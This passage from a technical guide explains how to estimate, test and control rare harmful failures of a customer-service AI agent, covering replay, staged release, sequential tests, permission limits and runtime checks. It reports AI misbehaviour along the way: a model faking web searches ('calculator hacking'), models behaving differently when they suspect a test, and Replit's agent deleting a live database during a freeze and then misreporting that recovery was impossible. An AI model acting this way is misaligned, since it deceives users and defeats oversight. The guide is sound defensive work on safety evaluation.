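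Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids both problems. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting their honest estimate. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the penalty is:

penalty = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α controls how much larger the penalty is for guessing too low than too high. When α is 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high receive about the same penalty. When α is 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times as large. The researchers also weight the penalties so that the same relative error counts about equally at every rate.

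They used the score to compare four estimators on three very small language models. Each estimator predicted how often a random input would make a given word the model's top choice, at rates from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Earlier researchers had run about 4 billion random inputs, which provided reliable answers to compare the estimates with.

The ranking depended on the penalty. With α at 1.5, a splitting method that works on the model's internal activity came first on two models and roughly tied on the third. With α at 2, the best was an older method that tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu conclude that testers should choose an estimator based on how much each kind of mistake matters. A team looking for catastrophic risks may prefer one that tends to overestimate. If the shop wanted to know whether a new version of its agent was safer than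 the last, it might not want such an estimator, because an overestimate that varies from case to case could hide the difference.

Averages can also hide the collapses described earlier. An estimator that is slightly too low 199 times and far too high once may look accurate in a small number of trials. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat each estimate many times and report the 95th-percentile error. For their rarest events on the smaller model, this was a factor of about 16 on average. With an error that large, an estimate of one in a million could mean anything from one of the shop's customers every eight months to 32 a month.

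### What each method needs

The shop probably rents its model through an API, so it can't steer the model or compare two stages of its training. It would have to ask the supplier to run those methods, or rely on splitting and extrapolation. None of the experiments above involved an agent that uses tools over a long conversation. The shop's limit is also about ten times lower than the rate of the rarest failures on which Reichherzer and colleagues could check ALE. The shop could use these estimates to compare versions of its agent and decide where to test more, but it shouldn't treat them as a substitute for millions of real conversations.

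| Method | Access needed | Labels needed | Range reached | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with steering (Angell and colleagues), one prompt | The model's weights | About 500 to 1,000 graded replies per prompt, plus safe and unsafe examples | About 1 in 10,000 | Kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces |
| Importance sampling with retraining (Yang and colleagues), one prompt | The model's weights and a smooth signal of closeness to failure | 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, after training | One in a billion, on small models and simple events | Failures that the signal doesn't point toward |
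| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues), one prompt | Word probabilities from the model before and after safety training | About 1,000 graded samples per batch, plus an ungraded scan | About 1 in 100,000 | A failure rate that doesn't follow a straight line |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues), one prompt | The ability to continue partial replies, and ideally the model's internal activity | A score for every finished reply, about 14,000 in the story test | About 1 in 100,000, on a tiny model | Failures that look harmless until late |
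| Gumbel-tail forecast (Jones and colleagues), many prompts | Word probabilities, or many replies to each prompt | A failure probability for each of 100 to 1,000 prompts | Up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test | Dangerous types of prompt missing from the test set |

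## Replaying real use and releasing in stages

The shop's current agent handles 2 million conversations a month, so the shop has a large record of what customers ask for. Before replacing that agent, the team can run the new version on old conversations, which puts nobody's account at risk but only approximates real use. The team can then measure real use by letting the new version serve a small share of customers, at some risk to them, and widen its use if the results are good.

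### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its form of replay deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues, who developed it there, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent user messages to the current model, keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
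4. Fix a grader for each kind of failure, and use the share of replies it flags as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

Fixing the graders before release keeps the comparison honest. A team that could adjust them afterwards could make almost any forecast look accurate.

In the shop, the team could replay a conversation up to the point where a customer with two accounts writes "close my old account," and see which account the new version picks. But most randomly drawn messages could not lead to a closure. If customers send an average of eight messages per conversation and only one of them could, a million replayed messages would test that decision only about 125,000 times.

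The replay also stops after one reply. If the new version asks for confirmation without naming the account, the team never sees the customer type "yes" and lose the wrong account. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. But their graders judged only the last reply, which is better suited to catching a chatbot's false statement than a misunderstanding that builds up over several messages.

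### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, developers using the API and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, including sexual content and lying about what a tool had returned.

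A team deciding whether to release a model most needs to know which failures will become more common. For nine of the 20 kinds of failure, OpenAI also had results from an older method, which tests each new model on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these failures changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the older method did so in 7. Three of the older method's six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the test prompts, so the test couldn't detect a change.

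Nine of the 13 cases come from releases that the researchers analyzed in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release. They then improved their method and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts were not significantly better than the hard prompts or than assuming each rate would stay the same. The revised forecasts beat the hard prompts on eight of nine kinds of failure, but this fell to six after the researchers corrected an error that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were.

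Replay did less well against the assumption that rates would stay the same. It came closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but it had no overall advantage on the researchers' main score. Many rates had barely changed since the previous model, GPT-5.2. Of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer for 8. This is encouraging, although a team can't know before release which rates will change.

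In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would mean forecasting 15 failures per 100,000 replies when the real number was 10.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking," in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They had predicted a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

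To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The users' messages then matched real use exactly, so any remaining error had to come from the replay setup. Problems with the setup explained most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold one. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and they have since fixed this. Without such mismatches, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

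Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that replay can reveal new kinds of failure. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. But this is only one failure, it was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

Replay can't find failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate five times the shop's limit. New kinds of failure have to be even more common to be found. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, a sample of 700,000 conversations could rule out only new failures more common than about 1 in 35,000.

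### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. An agent that double-checks account numbers only when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
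| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions a test of whether it behaves as intended | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in tests of behavior, none in tests of ability |
| The model reasons about how people are overseeing it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The copy that labeled the conversations relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. It mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, mostly when people were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. Its near-perfect score on traditional tests shows that a model can recognize them when asked, but doesn't prove that it behaves differently in them.

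The model's own reasoning is better evidence of that. A monitoring model judged that thoughts about being tested influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in tests of behavior than in replayed conversations. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 44% of runs of a test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, but never in several other tests of behavior. A model may notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

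Tidy sentences and account numbers like 12345 could reveal that the shop's invented customers are part of a test. Replaying real messages removes those clues, but an unrealistic response from a simulated tool could still reveal the test.

### Simulating the agent's tools

Letting an unreleased agent replay old conversations with live tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as closing real accounts. Playing back the recorded tool results is safe, but it fails as soon as the new version looks up something the old one didn't.

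Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, in which an agent may make hundreds of tool calls. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool calls and their results. It also had read-only access to network services.

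The researchers then showed a judging model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra materials, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and served as the judge, so a stronger model might still have noticed a difference. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and its failure rates were close to the real ones.

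The shop has an easier task because its agent uses only a few tools connected to one database. For each conversation, the team can restore a copy of the database from that date and let the new version search it with the ordinary lookup software. The team should also reproduce timeouts and other faults, since Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

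### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers usually can't see users' private conversations with a company's models, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This public collection contains chats with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, which users had agreed to share. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time.

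In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors from using public data were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure typical of agents, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done, than for other kinds. About two-thirds of the public conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A consumer group that wanted to test the shop's agent would learn little about account closures from these conversations.

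Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. The models came from four companies, and eleven had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool that uses invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods rated the same model as better in 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults, such as being too ready to comply. If it's the second, a good overall score from either method would be weak evidence about rare harms.

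### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new version receives a copy of each live message and writes a reply, but the customer sees only the old version's reply. Any command from the new version goes to a copy of the database. Unlike a replay of last month's conversations, this tests the new version on current messages and on the servers it will use after release, so it should avoid most of the mismatches that spoiled the calculator-hacking forecast.

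The shop can compare the two versions' decisions automatically. If they disagree on 1% of the 10,000 closures in a month, a person could review those 100 cases in about five hours. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the shop also needs its usual grader.

In six weeks, the new version could shadow 3 million real conversations without putting any customer's account at risk. By the rule of three, that many without a failure would support the shop's limit. But customers reply only to the old version. If the new version would have asked "Which account do you mean?" and the old one closes an account instead, the team never learns how the customer would have replied. A run without failures is good evidence about the new version's individual decisions but much weaker evidence about whole conversations. Running two agents also roughly doubles the shop's bill for the model.

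### Releasing to a few customers first

In a staged release, the team first gives the new version to a small share of customers and widens access only if the measurements are acceptable. The team should choose these customers at random and keep each one on the same version, so that it can trace a later complaint to the version that caused it.

The shop should also compare the new version with the old one over the same days. In OpenAI's data, failure rates often varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from that model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. If the shop compared this week's new version with last week's old one, it might blame the new version for the effects of a holiday sale.

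The table shows how likely the shop is to see at least one wrongful closure in a week if the new version exceeds its limit of one in a million conversations, assuming the grader catches every failure.

| Share of customers | Conversations in a week | 10 times the limit | 100 times the limit | 1,000 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,700 | 5% | 37% | 99% |
| 10% | 47,000 | 37% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
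| 50% | 233,000 | 90% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 100% | 467,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A week without incidents at 1% is almost no evidence that the new version is within its limit. The first stage is mainly useful for reducing the harm from serious faults. A version that wrongly closed an account in one of every 1,000 conversations would harm about 467 customers in a week if everyone had it, but only about five at 1%.

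The team can learn more from a small stage by also measuring more common events. At 1% of traffic, the agent should close about 23 accounts a week. If it closes 47, something has almost certainly changed, even if nobody has complained yet. The team could also count how often customers contact the shop again soon after a closure. But such measures can mislead. A 2025 update to ChatGPT did well in tests with a small share of users, and OpenAI still had to withdraw it.

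Teams usually control a staged release with feature switches, which are settings they can change without installing new software. One switch might decide which customers get the new version, and another might stop the agent from closing accounts while still letting it answer questions. Switches for different experiments can interfere with each other, which is partly why Anthropic's staff missed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful.

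Automatic rollback returns customers to the old version when a measurement crosses a limit set in advance. It works well for problems a program can detect within minutes, such as a burst of tool errors or a sudden rise in account closures, but badly for a wrongful closure that the customer discovers three weeks later. It also doesn't reopen accounts the agent has already closed. The shop has to keep a complete working copy of the old version, including its instructions, tools and settings. If the shop rents its model, it needs to know that the supplier won't retire the old model during the release.

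### Checking the results every day

A team running a staged release will want to look at the results every day, and an automatic rollback system may check them every minute. Ordinary significance tests are designed to be run once, at a time chosen in advance. Suppose the old and new versions are equally good, and the team compares how many customers complain about each. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference by luck. If the team tests after each of ten equal batches of customers and rolls back at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. With 20 batches it is about 25%, and if the team kept checking forever, a false alarm would be almost certain.

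The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, lets the team check after every conversation. The team first picks two failure rates to tell apart. The shop might choose its limit of one in a million (p₀) and a clearly unacceptable rate of ten in a million (p₁). After n conversations with k failures, it calculates how much more likely that result would be at the higher rate:

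ratio = (p₁ ÷ p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≈ 10ᵏ × e^(−9n ÷ 1,000,000)

Each failure multiplies the ratio by about ten, and each conversation without one lowers it slightly. For error rates of about 5% in each direction, the shop rolls back the new version if the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise keeps collecting data.

| Wrongful closures so far | Roll back if the latest came within the first | Accept if there are no more by |
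|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not apply | 327,000 conversations |
| 1 | Never, on one alone | 583,000 conversations |
| 2 | 184,000 conversations | 839,000 conversations |
| 3 | 440,000 conversations | 1,095,000 conversations |

Frequent checking does no harm here. If the new version really fails once in a million conversations, the ratio averages exactly 1 after any number of conversations. Since the ratio can't be negative, the chance that it ever reaches 19 is at most 1 in 19, no matter how often the team checks it. The same reasoning in reverse limits the chance of accepting a version that fails ten times in a million.

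Accepting a version means only that the evidence favors a failure rate of one in a million over ten in a million. A version that fails three times in a million, which is over the shop's limit, could be accepted or rejected. The test is also slow when few customers have the new version. At 1% of traffic, the shop would need 70 weeks to reach 327,000 conversations, compared with about ten days at 50%. It therefore has to rely on more common signals in the early stages, and can apply this test to wrongful closures only once many customers have the new version.

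Late complaints can also distort the result. If some customers take a month to notice their account is gone, yesterday's conversations look clean because nobody has complained yet. Counting them would lower the ratio too quickly and could let a bad version pass. The shop should count a conversation only after a grader has checked it or customers have had enough time to complain.

To estimate the failure rate rather than choose between two rates, a team can use a confidence sequence. This gives a new range after every conversation, with at least a 95% chance that all of the ranges contain the true rate. The team can therefore stop whenever it likes, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only if the team calculates it at a time fixed in advance. The drawback is that the ranges are wider than ordinary intervals.

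### Utah's staged trial of AI prescriptions

Some staged releases relax human supervision as more people use the system. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year trial in Utah of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments to adults who haven't visited a doctor. Patients answer questions about their health and upload photos of their faces, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

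ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards, every day. After that, doctors check only a sample of the prescriptions each week.

By the rule of three, 100 patients without a harmful prescription would show only that the rate is below about 3%. A second stage of 500 patients, also without one, would lower that limit to about 0.6%, which could still mean 60 harmful prescriptions among 10,000 patients. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a harmful prescription. These figures assume that the reviewing doctors recognize every harmful prescription and that the company doesn't change the system along the way.

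An earlier Utah trial has larger stages and covers a wider range of drugs. It lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Doctors check its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If doctors found no failures, those stages would support upper limits on the failure rate of about 1.2% and 0.3%.

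Both companies have reported how often doctors agree with their systems. Nolla Health says doctors agree with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations. In the first five months of the Doctronic trial, doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Those doctors worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review. Agreement is also a poor measure of rare harm, because two doctors may reasonably prefer different creams, and a doctor may agree too quickly to a dangerous prescription.

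The acne trial depends more on limiting what the system can do than on counting its mistakes. The system can choose only from treatments the company approved in advance. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, so its errors should usually be less serious than a mistake with a diabetes drug. Patients also check in weekly, and the company refers those who aren't improving to a clinician.

The state added its own protections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to have an effective plan for monitoring risks and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. It also specifies that the state is not endorsing the technology. The company sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has treated and any outcomes it has observed.

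These measures matter most in the third stage, when doctors see the fewest cases. If they reviewed a sample of 50 out of 1,000 prescriptions in a week, and one of the 1,000 was harmful, they would have a 5% chance of seeing it. Even in the second stage, a doctor may not spot a mistake until after the patient has started using the cream. Doctors can stop a bad prescription before it goes out only for the first 100 patients.

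## Stopping harmful actions while the system runs

The shop can't have employees approve 2 million conversations a month the way doctors approve the first prescriptions in Utah's acne trial, so it needs automatic runtime checks. Its list of hazards already identifies what to block. The checks can run before the agent reads a message, when it requests a tool, and before an action takes effect.

### Before the agent reads the message

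An input filter is usually a small model that scores each message for certain kinds of content and rejects it if the score is too high. In a system from the software company Databricks, all the blocking filters run at the same time. As soon as one rejects a message, the sender gets an error, and the main model never receives the message. A second set of filters examines the main model's output.

An input filter could reject a message that lists ten strangers' account numbers and asks the agent to close them all. It can't do much about "close my old account," an ordinary request whose danger depends on how many accounts the customer has and which one the agent picks.

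Another check flags inputs unlike any the team has tested. A common method converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance to the most similar conversations on record. The shop might flag a conversation as unfamiliar if this distance is greater than for 99% of past conversations. That would flag about 20,000 conversations a month, and employees would need 1,000 hours to handle them at three minutes each. The shop could instead let the agent continue answering questions in these conversations but remove its account-closing tool. If unfamiliar conversations are as common among closures as elsewhere, employees would handle only about 100 closures a month. The check would still miss many dangerous cases, because customers with two accounts mostly write familiar sentences.

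### Limits on permissions and spending

A permission limit holds whatever the agent decides, because other software enforces it. The shop could cap refunds at $200 each and $5,000 a day, and account closures at 50 an hour. The agent normally closes about 14 accounts an hour, so the closure limit would rarely block legitimate closures. It would prevent a fault from closing thousands of accounts overnight, but not from wrongly closing two a month.

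In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the product. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin's project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it.

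The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, so the agent still had the same access to the database. The table compares the freeze with limits that Replit or Lemkin could have set.

| Limit | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A written instruction to change nothing | No, the agent already had one |
| A login that reaches only a development copy of the database | Yes |
| A login that can read live data but not change it during a freeze | Yes |
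| A login that can edit live records but not delete them | Only if the limit covers every command that can destroy data, including overwriting |
| Backups that the agent can't alter | No, but they would have made recovery more certain |

Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases "to prevent this categorically." Replit also worked on its rollback system and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separation suits a coding agent, which can do most of its work on a copy. The shop's agent has to act on real accounts, so it needs narrower permissions, such as a login that can suspend accounts but not delete them.

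*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing both what such limits block and what they allow. The team attempts the forbidden action with the ordinary login and confirms that the database rejects it. It then checks that the login for exceptional cases permits the intended action but still blocks similar destructive ones. The team should repeat these tests after any change to roles or tools, because a change elsewhere can widen a permission without anyone noticing.

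Limits that are too tight prevent useful work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that automatically choose permissions for each task. One model removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku did so in 11%. The shop's agent does the same few jobs all day, so employees can set its permissions by hand.

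### Checking each action

An output check examines a reply or proposed action after the agent produces it. Some checks are ordinary programs, such as one that refuses to close an account unless the customer has typed the account number. Others are language models that judge whether the user asked for the action.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on a check of the second kind, the "auto mode" of Claude Code. Fixed rules come first, and they can forbid an action or require a person's approval, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the remaining steps:

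1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do edits inside the user's project.
2. For everything else, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If it flags the action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If the answer is still to block, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

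The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. Adding the second step reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used those cases to tune the quick check, so the 6.6% figure may understate how many dangerous actions that check misses.

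In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The shop faces the same problem when a customer types "yes" without knowing which account the agent is referring to.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six kinds of verification and found that voting and self-correction blocked doubtful results but didn't make the system more accurate. It recommends replacing generated answers with direct lookups where possible. In the shop, a program could read the customer's accounts from the database and ask the customer to pick one, instead of having the agent guess.

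### Where to run a check

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. The share of alarms that are true is:

share true = r × c ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the rate of the harm, c is the check's catch rate and f is its false alarm rate. Suppose the agent is exactly at its limit of two wrongful closures a month, and the shop's check has a catch rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

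| Where the check runs | Cases a month | True alarms | False alarms | Share true | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 2,000,000 | About 2 | About 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 hours |
| Account closures only | 10,000 | About 2 | About 10 | 1 in 6 | 36 minutes |

The check catches the same two wrongful closures whether it runs on every conversation or only on those that end in a closure, so running it on the other 1.99 million conversations only adds false alarms. But the shop needs to measure the false alarm rate on closures. If all 2,000 false alarms came from conversations that ended in a closure, running the check only on those would save no review time, and it would wrongly hold a fifth of closures.

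Narrowing a check can also leave gaps. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on ambiguous tasks and found that many of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier. The shop should therefore place its check at the database command that every account closure has to use, and not rely on the agent to announce a closure.

### Choosing the threshold

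If a check gives each closure a risk score, the shop has to decide how high a score must be before the check holds the closure. Conformal risk control chooses this threshold using held-out cases with known answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with n such cases and a setting λ, where a higher λ means a more cautious check. Each case has a loss Lᵢ(λ), which measures the harm the check lets through. The loss must never increase as λ rises, and it can't exceed a maximum B. The team also sets a limit α on the expected loss, which every case must meet at the most cautious setting. The method then picks the smallest λ for which:

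(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

If λ̂ is the chosen setting, the guarantee for the next case is:

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α

This works because the formula always gives a setting at least as cautious as the smallest λ that would keep the average loss within α over all n + 1 cases, including the unseen one. It does so by assuming that the unseen case will have the worst possible loss, B. The cases must also be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having the same joint probabilities in any order. The unseen case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most their average, which is within α.

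For the shop, the loss is 1 if a wrongful closure gets past the check and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. The limit α is 1 in 5,000 closures. Suppose employees labeled 10,000 closures proposed by a new version of the agent and found 20 wrongful.

| Hold closures that score at least | Wrongful closures let through | Harmless closures held | (Losses + 1) ÷ 10,001 | Within 1 in 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
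| 0.9 | 6 | 20 | 7 in 10,000 | No |
| 0.7 | 3 | 90 | 4 in 10,000 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 300 | Just under 2 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1,100 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |

The method picks 0.5, the least cautious of these thresholds that meets the limit. Employees would then spend about 16 hours a month reviewing 319 closures. The shop would need at least 4,999 labeled closures even if the check let nothing through, because with fewer the added 1 alone would exceed the limit. *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) uses the same method to limit how often a program passes radiotherapy plans that fall below a quality standard.

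The guarantee is an average over all the samples the team might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too lax. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues had a model outline growths in images of the gut and set a 10% limit on the average share of pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the model missed more than 10% in about 45% of the splits, though some of this variation comes from measuring each split on only 781 images.

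The guarantee also applies only to the average across customers, so those with two accounts could face a much higher risk than others while the overall rate stayed within the limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to control the average of the worst losses, but it still requires exchangeable cases.

Live closures therefore have to resemble the labeled ones. If one closure in 5,000 came from a new kind of impostor whom the check always missed, the expected rate could double to 2 in 5,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a general bound for such changes:

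E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + B × Σ TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁)

TV is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. The sum runs over all the labeled cases. With 10,000 cases, a distance of one in 10,000 for each brings the sum to 1, and the bound then allows any loss. The check itself can make the distributions differ, since an agent that gets a refusal may try another way to finish the task.

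### Why a second check may add little

Suppose the shop runs two checks that each miss 10% of wrongful closures. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. In general, the calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the two checks miss exactly the same cases, the second probability is 1 and the second check adds nothing.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how large this effect can be. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it. They also ran the same commands through auto mode. The published totals imply these results:

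| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers caught 13.6% of all dangerous commands but only 5% of those that auto mode missed, so adding their decisions would have reduced the number missed to 110. Multiplying the two miss rates would have predicted about 100.

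Checks can also miss the same harmful actions because they all lack the same information. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents routine jobs such as deleting old test files. The requests often left out a rule, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files. The automatic checks approved 54% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

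A stronger model didn't solve this problem. In Codex and Qwen Code, it missed slightly more of the same actions. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second step, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

Stating the missing rules helped much more. The three checks then missed 8% to 26% of the forbidden actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. In a separate test of nine models, stating the rules cut misses from 58% to 9%, and also showing the models the tools' results cut them to 2%. When the agents repeated the jobs with the rules included, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

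These conditions are favorable because the researchers took the rules from the answer key and the original tasks were deliberately vague. Even so, the shop should tell both its agent and its check to close only the account the customer has identified by number, and give the check the list of that customer's accounts. It should also make the rule binding, because in one test Codex's check rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, then approved 16 of them, mostly because it rated the damage as small or reversible.

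The two sets of results for Claude Code differ mainly because they measure different failures. Auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, but a wrongful closure is more like deleting the wrong person's files. The shop can therefore learn little from a supplier's catch rate until it tests the check on wrongful closures.

### Cost, delay and skipped checks

Safety checks use computing power and add delay. OpenAI reported in 2025 that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. When several checks run at once, the user waits only for the slowest. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis argues that tests of safety filters should measure misses, false alarms, delay and cost together, because products differ in which matters most.

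A check may also fail to run. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a software practitioner's article, warns that teams often give checks much less capacity than the main model, so the checks are overwhelmed first when traffic surges. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) describes load tests of SGLang, software for running language models. With 64 simultaneous users, the server dropped 18.38% of safety checks when it cleared memory in its standard way. With protected memory handling, it ran for six hours without missing any.

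If the shop's check had a catch rate of 99% but the server skipped 18.38% of closures at random, the real catch rate would be:

0.99 × (1 − 0.1838) ≈ 81%

About 19 times as many wrongful closures would get through, and testing the check on its own wouldn't reveal the problem. This assumes the system "fails open," meaning an action goes ahead when its check doesn't finish. A system that "fails closed" holds the action instead. Failing closed is clearly better for closures, because few customers mind waiting an hour for their account to close. The shop might reasonably let answers about opening hours through. It should test both settings under holiday-sale traffic with every check switched on.

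### Asking a person to confirm

A customer or employee often makes the last check before an irreversible action. Customers frequently leave out information the agent needs. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on requests that refer to "the old one" or "the stale config" when several things match, so the agent must ask or guess. A confirmation message helps only if it resolves the ambiguity, so the shop's message should give the account number and list the store credit and receipts the customer will lose.

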